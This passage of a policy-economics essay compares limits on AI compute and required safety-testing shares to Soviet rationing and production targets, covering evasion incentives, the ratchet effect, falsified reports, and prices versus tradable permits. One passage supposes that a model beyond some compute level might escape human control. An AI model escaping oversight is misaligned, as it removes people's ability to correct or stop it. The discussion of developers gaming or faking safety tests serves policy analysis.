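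Only some of these responses would be evasion. Buying chips before a rule takes effect is legal and often prudent. An exaggerated forecast is gaming, and it becomes evasion if the developer supports it with false claims, such as contracts that do not exist. Leasing compute is evasion only if the developer breaks a restriction on transfers and hides the breach.

### The gap between shadow price and market price

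The *shadow price* of compute is what one more chip-hour is worth to the developer that uses it. A developer that can buy as many chip-hours as it wants keeps buying until the next one is worth no more than it costs, so its shadow price is about equal to the market price. A ceiling stops the developer sooner, while further chip-hours are still worth more to it than they cost.

Suppose that a chip-hour costs $4 and that a developer would buy 150 million of them, but the ceiling allows only 100 million. Another chip-hour is then worth $10 to the developer, and the value declines steadily to $4 as it approaches 150 million. The first chip-hour above the ceiling brings a gain of $6 and the last brings nothing, so the total gain from evasion is

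S = ½ × 50 million × $6 = $150 million.

If the ceiling were 125 million chip-hours, the gap would be $3 and S would be ½ × 25 million × $3, or $37.5 million. Halving the cut in the developer's use therefore reduces the gain from evasion by three quarters. The exact ratio depends on the steady decline in value assumed here, but a deep cut will generally be much more tempting to evade than a shallow one.

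A shortage also raises the gain from evading a minimum share for safety work. The developer in the earlier example owed 20% of its compute and delivered 5%, so it withheld about 131 million chip-hours. At the market price of $4 per chip-hour, it saved $526 million. But if it could not obtain more chips, and each withheld hour was worth $10 in training, it gained about $1.3 billion. The full $10 counts because the developer pays for the chips either way. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it would rise from about $2.1 billion to about $5.3 billion. A regulator that based fines on the rental price of chips would therefore set them much too low in a shortage.

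### Scarce testing capacity

Testing could come to resemble Kornai's shortage economy even more closely than compute does, especially if a government institute tested models for free. Kornai calls Hungary's state health service an island of the shortage economy that survived into capitalism. Care is nominally free, so patients join long waiting lists, accept doctors and medicines they would not have chosen, and slip "gratitude money" to the staff. A free service with too few doctors is enough to cause this behavior, even if patients do not have soft budgets.

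A developer rarely knows months in advance when a model will be ready, so it would have good reason to reserve extra testing slots. Suppose an evaluation team works 48 weeks a year and four developers each release three models in that time. The team can spend four weeks on each model. If every developer instead books five slots, and the team divides its year equally among the 20 bookings, each slot shrinks to 2.4 weeks. If the developers then cancel eight bookings too late for anyone else to use them, the evaluators sit idle for about 19 weeks, and all 12 models still get the shortened test.

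Evaluators with 2.4 weeks instead of four would probably keep the automated question sets, which run quickly, and cut back on specialists' slower attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Every developer in this example could still truthfully say that evaluators had tested its models, and the minimum number of tests would be met. But the quality of the tests would fall, even though no developer intended to weaken them.

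Something similar could happen to auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and Latham & Watkins expects few people to qualify. A developer that signed up a good audit firm several years ahead would be doing nothing wrong, but competitors that waited would have fewer firms to choose from.

### What changes when firms have hard budgets

The firms Kornai described belonged to a state that would not let them fail, whereas AI developers answer to investors. Many developers spend more than they earn, but this alone does not make their budgets soft, because investors who fund years of losses in the hope of a large profit can stop if that hope fades. A developer's budget becomes soft when the developer expects someone to cover its losses even after the investment has turned out badly.

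Private companies can develop that expectation. Kornai lists private firms and banks among the organisations with soft budgets, and says governments rescue them for reasons that include lost jobs, damage to other businesses and lower tax revenue. A government that considered an AI developer indispensable to national security would have another reason to rescue it.

Most of the predictions do not depend on rescue, however:

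| Response | Would rationing cause it if budgets were hard? | What a soft budget adds |
|---|---|---|
| Early purchase and hoarding | Yes, if the expected loss from a shortage exceeds the holding cost | Larger stocks, kept against smaller risks |
| Inflated applications | Yes, if larger requests bring larger shares | Less worry about paying for a surplus |
| Informal leasing | Yes, if some users value the input more than others | Buyers who care less about the price |
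| Priority by influence | Yes, if officials have discretion | Lobbying for rescue as well as for supplies |
| Speculative booking of evaluators | Yes, if cancelling costs little | Booking fees that deter less |
| Demand that barely responds to price | No | This is its main effect |

The last row matters most for policy. If a developer has a hard budget, a regulator can discourage padding by charging for what the developer requests, and can discourage evasion with fines. Neither measure works well on a firm that passes its costs to somebody else. If a rescuer would pay a share s of any penalty, the developer gains from evasion whenever

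S > p(1 − s)F.

If s is one half, the regulator must double the penalty to get the same effect. A government that rationed compute while subsidising a favoured developer would weaken its own fines in this way.

### The compute shortage of 2026

AI companies ran short of compute in 2026 even though no law limited how much they could use. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began using up five-hour usage allowances in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, told the magazine that AI companies preferred to limit usage so that everybody got some service, but he expected them to raise prices eventually.

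The companies' flat monthly fees had much the same effect as free health care. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another request, but the company pays for the computing, and Heim estimates that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much to serve. Subscribers therefore ask for more than the company can supply at that price. Anthropic also began to direct users by default to a smaller and cheaper model, so some subscribers received a substitute they had not chosen. Rationing and forced substitution can evidently arise between private companies and paying customers, even when neither side expects to be rescued.

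The developers' own purchases looked more like those of firms with hard budgets. Heim said that a company in Anthropic's position wants to build exactly as much capacity as it needs, because unused data centres waste huge sums. A socialist factory manager would have had much less to fear from a surplus. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon order Nvidia chips years in advance. But a company that needs several years to build a data centre would do this even if it expected no shortage, so the orders are not evidence of hoarding, let alone evasion.

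Companies also rationed and leased compute among themselves. Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* relays a Financial Times account, based on unnamed sources, that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because Meta wanted more than Google could supply. Meta then asked employees to use the models more efficiently. Google was also short of capacity and agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use xAI's data centres. The price helped move computing power to a company that valued it highly. Google had no need to hide the contract in 2026, but a developer might try to hide a similar one under a quota that prohibited transfers.

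None of the three outlets describes developers inflating their orders or holding chips they did not need. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because a journalist would struggle to observe either. Surplus chips are harder to notice than surplus steel sitting in a yard, because a developer can use them for experiments it would otherwise have skipped.

Chip manufacturers also have a strong reason to question large orders. Heim said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and then failed to use about 80% of its capacity. He imagined Sam Altman asking TSMC for a hundred times more chips and being told he was crazy. An agency that handed out compute allowances would face no comparable loss if it believed an exaggerated application, so padding could be a bigger problem under a quota than in the market.

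A legal ceiling would also differ from the 2026 shortage in that new factories could not ease it, because the law would fix how much computing developers could do. When chips are scarce in a market, their price tends to rise towards what they are worth to developers, and manufacturers expand. TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion during the year on new capacity. Under a ceiling, chips might even become cheaper as developers bought fewer of them, while an additional chip-hour remained very valuable to a developer at its limit. The gap between that value, the shadow price, and the market price would then widen, and developers would have more to gain from evading the ceiling than they had from any response to the 2026 shortage.

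## Production targets: why firms under-deliver and report falsely

Soviet planners rationed what a factory received and told it how much to produce. A limit on compute resembles the ration, and a required minimum of safety work resembles the production target. Targets gave managers reasons to hold back good results, neglect whatever the planners did not count, and lie about what they did count. A developer required to devote a fixed share of its compute to safety work, or to run a fixed number of tests, would have some of the same reasons.

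### How a good year raises the next target

The ratchet effect arises because planners use current performance to set future targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory manager must therefore weigh a larger bonus now against harder targets later.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. The planner then raises the next target by a share λ of any excess, or lowers it by the same share of any shortfall. The manager discounts future income at an annual rate r.

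If the factory produces one more unit this year and its later output stays the same, the manager gains b now. Next year's target is λ higher, which costs the manager bλ. The factory then beats that target by λ less than it otherwise would have, so the planner raises the following target by less, and the increase shrinks to λ(1 − λ), then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Each year's loss is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before in present value, so the losses add up to

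bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + … = bλ/(r + λ).

Subtracting this from b gives the effective reward for the extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ).

With λ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the manager keeps 0.1/0.5, or 20% of b. If b is $100, the manager receives $100 now and loses $40 next year, $24 the year after, then $14.40, and so on. These losses eventually total $100, so the manager gains only by receiving the money before paying it back. If the planner added 40% of the excess every quarter instead of every year, the manager would keep only about 6% of b. A manager who expects to change jobs soon cares less about later targets, which means a higher r, and at r = 0.5 would keep 56%.

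The formula takes the planner's rule as given. Laffont and Tirole (1988) class Weitzman's article with work on "nonoptimal mechanisms". A planner who could commit to keeping the target unchanged would avoid the problem.

A developer that exceeded a safety floor would probably receive no bonus, which makes the ratchet more harmful. The developer from the first section spends about $3.5 billion a year on compute, so an extra percentage point of safety work costs it about $35 million. Suppose that doing this extra work for one year raises its floor by 0.4 points from the next year on, and that it then delivers exactly what it owes. It pays a further $14 million every year, which is worth $140 million today at a discount rate of 10%. The extra point therefore costs it $175 million, five times the direct cost. The multiple is (r + λ)/r, with r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, which is the inverse of the share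 of the bonus that the Soviet manager kept.

A developer that found something alarming in March might want to double its safety work for the rest of the year. Under this rule, its finance department would have a reason to object, or to record the extra work as product development. The regulator would receive a false report that understated the company's safety work. This can happen even without a formal rule, if the developer expects that officials who see it manage 15% will decide that 10% was too low.

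The ratchet effect arises in capitalist firms as well as in planned economies, as Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but these almost disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. Employees can leave an employer that responds to good work by demanding more, but a developer can't so easily leave a country whose regulator does the same.

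### More tests, less depth

Planners also had trouble with work they could not count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it cannot. If the employer measures task 1 exactly, the best reward for another unit of it is

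B₁ − B₂ × D.

Here B₁ is the value of another unit of task 1, and B₂ is that of another unit of task 2. D is the number of units of task 2 the worker gives up to do one more unit of task 1. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write it as C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.) If the two tasks make each other easier, D is negative and the employer should pay more than B₁. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, the employer should pay less, and perhaps nothing.

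Suppose that a developer's evaluation team has 2,400 working hours before a model's release. An automated test takes 20 hours. An expert investigation, in which specialists try repeatedly to provoke dangerous behaviour, takes 400. The regulator requires a number of tests but has no way to count good investigations:

| Tests required | Hours spent on tests | Hours left | Expert investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
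| 20 | 400 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 400 | 1 |
| 120 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

Each additional test displaces one twentieth of an investigation, so D is 0.05. If a test is worth 1 and an investigation 30, the best reward for another test is 1 − 30 × 0.05, or −0.5, so the regulator would do better to discourage further tests than to require them. If an investigation were worth only 10, the best reward would be 0.5, half of what a test is worth. The developer that completes 120 tests has the most impressive report, but no specialist has examined its model at length.

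Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage and offer no reward for the measured one. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward a builder for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial construction often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder who hurries cannot easily skimp on it. A required number of safety tests would likewise do less harm if evaluators agreed on what a thorough test involved.

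The fixed-wage result depends on people doing some good work without a reward. This is a reasonable assumption for many teachers and builders, but less obviously true of an AI company in a race. If a developer would not have carried out any expert investigations without the rule, the required tests displace nothing, and D is zero. The two-firm argument for a floor rests on the premise that competition discourages voluntary safety work. The objection that a floor crowds out better work is therefore strongest for developers that already test carefully, and a single rule for all developers would help at some and do damage at others.

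One remedy in the model is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could have one team run the required tests and another investigate whatever looked worrying. But the same managers would set both teams' budgets, and they could shrink the second team to pay for the first.

People who face a numerical target may neglect other work, and some cheat to meet it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. A developer could similarly train its model on the questions evaluators plan to ask.

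### What Soviet managers told Berliner

For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner spent seven months in Germany among former Soviet citizens displaced by the war. They described managers who hoarded materials, rushed production at the end of each month, and favoured goods that were easy to make over goods that customers needed. Managers also tried to persuade planners to set low targets.

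The bonus system gave factory directors good reason to report falsely. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites Berliner's finding that a director who missed a month's target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. A director at 99% of the target therefore had far more to gain from one more point than a director at 80% or 110%. A safety-testing minimum with a large fine for any shortfall would create a similar incentive for AI developers just below it.

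Berliner's informants said that taking a figure "out of the air" was a great crime that managers rarely risked. But managers frequently decided to "prolong the day", which meant counting some of next month's output in this month's report. Later interviewers also heard that small falsifications were common and large ones dangerous. However, emigrants often knew of such events only at second hand, and anyone who had falsified accounts had a motive to describe the practice as minor.

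### False reports in the Soviet archives

The archives contain larger frauds than the interviews suggest. Harrison, an economic historian, used two sets of records. The first comes from a campaign against *pripiski*, or "add-ons", the fictional output that managers reported. After a secret government decree in July 1946, Soviet courts held 160 trials for this offence between October 1946 and June 1947, and the files contain summaries of 59. The second is a set of 101 investigations by the Communist Party's control commission, covering 1943 to 1962. The investigators considered 88 cases proven.

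In the ten trials for which there is a figure, the fraud covered an average of 25% of the plan. In 29 party investigations the average was 22%. Officials probably picked out serious cases, so these averages do not describe the ordinary false report. Harrison sorts the party's cases by method, and each method has a plausible counterpart under a safety floor:

| Method | Soviet example | Cases | Possible counterpart |
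|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | A textile factory met its plan with equipment that planners did not know it had | 5 | Keeping undeclared evaluators or chips to cover a later shortfall |
| Borrowing from the next period | A tank factory reported August's tanks as finished when it completed them in September | 21 | Reporting a test before it is complete |
| Simple fraud | City officials accepted 36 unfinished apartment blocks, some without roofs | 15 | Counting a trivial or abandoned test |
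| Joint scheme with the buyer | A state office issued receipts for potatoes it never received | 23 | Obtaining an evaluator's signature for work nobody did |

Another 31 cases do not fit any of these categories, and some cases involved more than one method.

On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August target, but it did not finish until 15 September. By the end of September it had produced only 56% of that month's quota. The provincial party secretary, whose reputation depended partly on the factory, told the director to complete the rest by 5 October. The factory claimed 100.3% on 2 October but did not reach the target until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister awarded it third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory had not earned the prize and grumbled, which is probably how the party's investigators found out.

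Borrowing from the next period, which means reporting output before it is finished, was among the milder Soviet frauds because an army can still use a tank that arrives two weeks late. It would be one of the more serious ways to cheat on a testing requirement, because a safety test that finishes two weeks after a model's release cannot stop the release.

The joint schemes matter for any minimum quota that relies on somebody else to confirm delivery. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, Ukraine, paid local farms 680,000 rubles and gave them receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to deliver in spring. When the farms could not deliver, they bought the missing potatoes back at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms met their target and the state office bought and sold 2,000 tons. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial towns of eastern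 Ukraine had no potatoes.

The state office cooperated because it had a target of its own. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if a government expected it to complete a set number of evaluations each year and it depended on developers for access to their models. Illinois forbids paying auditors fees that depend on their findings, but an auditor with a quota of audits could still be tempted to cooperate in the same way.

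False claims usually stopped near the target. In the 16 party cases that give a figure, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, although managers could earn generous rewards for producing more. Harrison attributes this to the ratchet effect, because a manager who claimed 120% would have been given a higher target. A larger lie would also have been easier to notice. If developers had to devote 20% of their compute to safety and all reported between 20% and 21%, a regulator might suspect false reporting, but honest developers that wanted to do no more than required would report the same figures.

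Similar incentives seem to matter in modern companies. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6% of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud. The figure was 10.5% where performance-related pay made up to half of executives' total pay, and 15.5% where it made up more. The survey cannot show that bonuses caused the fraud, because firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways. A board still has reason to hesitate before tying most of an executive's pay to a safety share that the same executive reports.

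Much of the cheating on safety-testing quotas might be subtler than inventing tests. A review of 18 studies, cited by Harrison, found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating data, while 34% admitted to lesser malpractice such as dropping data points. Safety evaluators do similar work, so if a company pressed them for good results, they might rarely fabricate data but often omit unfavorable findings.

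### Severe laws, lenient officials

The penalties in 1946–47 were severe. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged in the first four months of the campaign. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. The average sentence rose by three to five months for each additional conspirator, and ringleaders received about a year more. But the campaign lasted less than a year, and by the summer of 1947 the Russian justice minister was asking to stop sending monthly reports because there was so little to put in them.

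In normal times the party dealt with offenders itself. Four out of five of its cases ended in a job transfer or something milder, and officials considered prosecution in only one case out of seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud, so a manager who intended to lie had little reason to keep the fraud small.

The chance of detection was also low. Harrison calculates, on illustrative assumptions, that only about one minor violation in a thousand reached the records. Evasion pays when the saving exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection (S > pF). If that chance was one in a thousand, the penalty had to be more than a thousand times the saving to deter evasion, and a reprimand was far smaller than that.

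The Soviet authorities were lenient partly because experienced managers were scarce. Managers' superiors were also often accomplices, since a local party leader looked successful when local factories did. A government might be just as reluctant to punish one of the few companies able to build a leading AI model, especially if its armed forces used that company's products. An AI regulator would probably have a better chance of detecting violations, because it would have only a handful of developers to watch, whereas Soviet investigators faced tens of thousands of enterprises. But officials might still be willing to impose only penalties well below the legal maximum.

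### Whether a target is worth having if firms cheat

A defender of targets can reply that Soviet officials knew about the false reports. They tolerated some lies because a manager who invented the last few per cent of a plan had still worked hard to produce the rest. In the simple model Harrison uses, managers meet a target with a mixture of production and deception, and each gets harder the more they do of it. Raising the target therefore increases both lying and real output.

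The same reasoning applies to a safety floor. Suppose a developer would voluntarily give safety work 5% of its compute, but the law requires 20%. It has to cover the other 15 points with real work or false claims. If the cost of lying rises four times as steeply as the cost of real work, the cheapest mixture is 12 points of work and 3 of lies. The developer then delivers 17% and reports 20%, so it evades the rule but still more than triples its safety work. If weaker enforcement made lying only as costly as real work, it would deliver 12.5%, still more than the voluntary 5%.

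This result holds only if larger lies are punished more heavily than small ones. Under a fixed maximum fine, a developer may do best either to comply fully or to cheat on a large scale, as the first section showed. The party's lenient and haphazard penalties would have had a similar effect.

The Soviet evidence is consistent with the defender's reply. Even in frauds serious enough for a trial or a party investigation, managers had typically produced about three quarters of the planned output. But this does not establish the reply, because nobody knows how much they would have produced without a target.

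The reply fails when a target is far out of reach. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Officials in Riazan province, which led the campaign, slaughtered livestock on a huge scale, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as already made. The scandal became public in January 1961. According to official figures, meat production in 1960 and 1961 was slightly lower than in 1959.

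Harrison argues that the lies in Riazan did less harm than honest compliance would have, because officials who cheated less would have had to slaughter even more animals. A developer might face a milder version of this choice if the law required more tests than its qualified staff could perform. It could meet the quota honestly by moving people off more urgent security work, or it could leave them there and report tests it had not run.

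But false reports do harm in safety testing that they did not do in meat production, because a safety test is useful mainly for finding out whether a model is dangerous. If a developer invents the result, the regulator may permit a release that it would otherwise have stopped, and may be worse off than if it had required no test and remained suspicious. A small shortfall against a required minimum of compute or staff time does less harm. Researchers who receive 17% of a company's chips instead of the promised 20% can still do most of their work, so a government could sensibly accept some under-delivery there while treating a false test result as a serious offence.

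## The case for prices, tradable permits and duties on the whole company

Some critics of quotas share the regulator's aims but would use another instrument. A regulator would have to set quotas with little knowledge of developers' costs, much as Soviet planners usually set each factory's output without knowing what it would cost to produce. A government could instead charge developers for each chip-hour and let them decide how many to use. It could cap total national compute use and let developers trade shares of the cap. Or it could impose duties on any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, regardless of how much compute it uses.

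### When a price does better than a quantity

If the regulator knew everything, it could get the same result by setting a price or by limiting the quantity. The developer in the shortage example wanted 150 million chip-hours at $4 each, but a ceiling held it to 100 million, where one more chip-hour was worth $10 to it. A fee of $6 per chip-hour would raise the developer's cost to $10, and it would choose to buy only 100 million.

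Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which instrument does better when the regulator has to choose before it knows the costs. He writes q for the amount of something desirable. Here q is restraint, meaning the compute that developers forgo. Restraint brings the public a benefit B(q) and costs developers C(q). The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

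C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further unit of restraint costs than the one before. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit is worth less. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. A price is better when Δ is positive, and a quantity is better when Δ is negative. Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″, so a quantity is better when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises.

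If σ² and C″ both equal 1, Δ is (B″ + 1)/2. This gives −1 when B″ is −3, so a quantity is better, and +0.25 when B″ is −0.5, so a price is better.

To see why, suppose that restraint turns out to cost developers one unit more at the margin than the regulator expected. Under a quota, they deliver the planned amount anyway. Under a fee, they cut their restraint by a whole unit, which brings its marginal cost back down to the fee. The ideal response lies somewhere between:

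| | B″ = −3 | B″ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in restraint | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| Change under a quota | 0 | 0 |
| Change under a fee | −1 | −1 |
| Loss from using a quota | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Loss from using a fee | 1.125 | 0.083 |
| Δ (quota's loss minus fee's loss) | −1 | +0.25 |

The losses are the same if costs turn out one unit lower than expected.

A fee is especially risky when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the fee then produces far too much restraint or far too little. With B″ at −0.5, reducing C″ from 1 to 0.1 changes Δ from +0.25 to −20.

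Fees do better against fixed individual quotas when many firms have different costs, because firms that can hold back at lower cost do more of it. With B″ at −3, Δ would rise from −1 to +0.25 if there were six developers whose costs varied independently. But AI developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so a surprise about costs would probably affect most of them. If the correlation between their costs were 0.5, Δ would be about −0.38, and quotas would still be better.

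Charging a price still requires honest measurement. Weitzman assumes that the regulator can accurately monitor what firms do, and notes that under either instrument firms have reason to mislead it beforehand about their costs. The developer in the example could gain at most $150 million by evading the ceiling. Under the $6 fee, it could gain $750 million by hiding all its computing, because it would also avoid paying the $600 million due on the first 100 million chip-hours. *The Optimal Pricing of Pollution When Enforcement is Costly* concludes that the best pollution tax generally requires enforcement strict enough to make every firm comply fully.

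A ceiling may also be easier to check than a fee. Weitzman points out that prices are at a disadvantage if an inspector can easily tell whether a firm has reached a given level but struggles to measure how much it has done. An inspector enforcing a ceiling on training runs has to establish only whether a run exceeded it, while collecting a fee requires somebody to count every chip-hour.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

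Some supporters of a ceiling believe that beyond a certain amount of compute, a model might escape human control. If so, a little more restraint is worth an enormous amount near that point and much less elsewhere, so B″ is strongly negative there. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government that offered a price per flight would get the cheapest planes, but perhaps too few. Ordering airlines and the military to supply the planes would cost more than necessary but would be the better choice.

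The argument for a ceiling is weaker if nobody knows where the danger point is. Suppose a catastrophe costing 100 will occur if developers' restraint falls short of some critical amount, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each further unit of restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, so each is worth 1. Marginal benefit is then constant, B″ is zero, and Δ is +0.5, which favours a fee. If the regulator knew that the critical amount was between 49 and 51, each unit in that range would be worth 50, units outside it would be worth nothing, and a fixed quantity would be much safer. Supporters of a ceiling therefore need evidence about where the danger point is, as well as a reason to think it is sharp.

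Weitzman's formula contains no term for uncertainty about benefits. He assumes that this uncertainty moves the marginal benefit line up or down without changing its slope, but averaging over many possible danger points flattens the line.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that the regulator may not know how strongly developers would respond to a fee. Weitzman extends his formula to this case by multiplying B″ by 1 + δ², where δ is the standard deviation of the response divided by its expected size. With B″ at −0.5, the fee's advantage of 0.25 disappears when δ reaches 1, so that the standard deviation equals the expected response. That much uncertainty seems plausible for companies racing one another with investors' money. Weitzman expects planners to often prefer quantities because they are better for avoiding very bad mistakes. This reply fails if marginal benefits are completely flat (B″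 = 0), though a government might still refuse to treat human extinction as just a large loss multiplied by a probability.

Economists who favour a tax on carbon dioxide argue that the marginal benefit of cutting emissions is flat. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the damage comes from all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that. If the danger from AI grows gradually with the whole industry's research, one year's computing may also add only a tiny fraction of the danger, and a fee would be reasonable. If the danger comes from one exceptionally large training run, the rescue flights are a better comparison.

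Fishery regulators also do not know where the danger lies. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) cite a finding by Weitzman that taxes do better than tradable quotas when regulators are unsure how well a fish stock will reproduce. Fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarce, so a tax can make boats stop while enough fish remain. A chip-hour does not become more expensive as a model becomes more dangerous, so a compute fee would not stop developers in the same way.

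### Tradable permits for compute

Under a system of tradable permits, the government limits total compute and developers buy and sell permits to use it. If another chip-hour is worth $10 to one developer and $5 to another, the second can sell the first a permit for $7, and both gain. Officials still have to distribute or auction the permits, but they don't have to guess which developer needs compute most.

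Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the electrical power that large AI companies use for inference. They exclude training because they think a cap on all computing would harm advanced research. Each company would receive free allowances according to

A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output in FLOP, and B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor" that the government can, for example, raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations. (These are not Weitzman's B and C.) Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using more than they held.

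Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of inference, the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of inference, and C is 1. Each company receives 90 allowances. The more efficient company uses 80 units of power and sells its 10 spare allowances to the other company, which uses 100 units.

But if both companies doubled their inference, the formula would give each 180 allowances. The scheme is therefore more like an efficiency standard than a ceiling on computing. It might encourage companies to run extra inference now to claim more free allowances later, much as socialist factories exaggerated their needs.

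Bornstein and Bedi support the proposal with a mathematical model of one company, and they use no measurements of how real developers behave. The company chooses x, the number of operations, to balance better performance against cost. If an operation costs a and performance improves according to an exponent k, it chooses

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

An allowance price of b raises the effective cost of each operation from a to a + b, since each one uses an allowance that the company could have sold. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company cuts x from 10 to about 7.1. If it received free allowances for 10, it could sell the unused 2.9 or so and would be better off than without the scheme.

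This shows little more than that companies use less of something when it costs more. The model assumes an allowance price instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If every company received allowances for 10 operations and wanted only 7.1, they would all try to sell the surplus, and the price would fall until it no longer discouraged anyone.

The proposal is meant to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi worry about a few companies controlling very powerful AI, but their scheme would let a company train a model of any size. They are also encouraged by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had a reason to find more efficient methods because of American export controls. Someone concerned about dangerous models could find the same example worrying, because a developer that gets more from each operation can build a more capable model under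 the same limit.

A permit system aimed at catastrophic risk would have to cover training, and trading could then concentrate compute in one company. Suppose six developers each receive permits for 400 million chip-hours a year, and a dangerous training run would need a billion. No developer could do the run with its own permits, but one could buy the other 600 million from its rivals without changing the national total. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes. Chip-hours are not perfect substitutes here, because a billion used in one training run would be more dangerous than a billion spread across six companies.

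Saving permits causes a similar problem. A developer that left 200 million chip-hours unused in each of three years could do the same run in the fourth. Using a two-period model, Weitzman (2018) shows that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than letting firms save and borrow permits. The regulator could forbid saving and limit each training run, but developers would then face a fixed quota again.

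Trading also favours buyers with the most money. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, concludes that rationing is better than prices at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when incomes are very unequal or needs are similar. Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling spare permits. The income would help with their bills, but a company that sold permits it needed for its own research would give up the access the scheme was meant to provide.

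### Adding a fee and a subsidy

A permit system holds the total fixed even if the regulator has badly misjudged what the limit will cost. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes combining permits with prices to correct this. Firms can trade permits, pay a fee to exceed them, or collect a subsidy for leaving them unused. The fee sets a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy sets a floor, because no firm will pay another more than the fee or sell for less than the subsidy.

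In the earlier example, the regulator wanted developers to use 100 million chip-hours and expected one more to be worth $6 above its market price. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 100 million, charges $8 for each chip-hour beyond that, and pays $4 for each unused permit. If one more chip-hour turns out to be worth $9 above its market price, developers pay the $8 charge and use about 108 million. If it is worth only $3 above, they collect the $4 payment and use about 92 million. If it is worth between $4 and $8 above, they use exactly 100 million.

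A well-chosen mixture cannot do worse than a simple fee or ordinary permits, because both are special cases of it. It becomes a simple fee if the fee and the subsidy are both $6, and ordinary permits if the fee is prohibitive and there is no subsidy.

The mixture is less suitable for a limit that nobody should cross. A developer that expected to gain a decisive lead might be willing to pay $800 million for another 100 million chip-hours at $8 each. If the regulator raised the fee until no developer would pay it, the fee would act as a ceiling again. The subsidy also rewards false reports. A developer that hid 10 million chip-hours and reported the permits for them as unused would collect $40 million from the government.

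There may also be too few AI developers for permits to work well. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) notes that a small number of firms may not sustain a competitive permit market. A leading AI developer might refuse to sell permits to a rival at any reasonable price, or buy extra permits to keep them from the rival.

*Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) adds that regulators may find the Roberts–Spence scheme too complicated to administer. A regulator could instead adjust a single fee every year until developers used the desired amount of compute. But developers who expected this could change their behaviour to influence the next fee, much as Soviet managers held back output to keep the next target low.

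### Why Dean Ball would stop counting compute

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, thinks compute is the wrong thing for regulators to count. In *Hyperdimensional's Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay from his newsletter, he compares compute thresholds with American rules that regulate larger banks more heavily. Banks generally want to grow anyway, but AI developers already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

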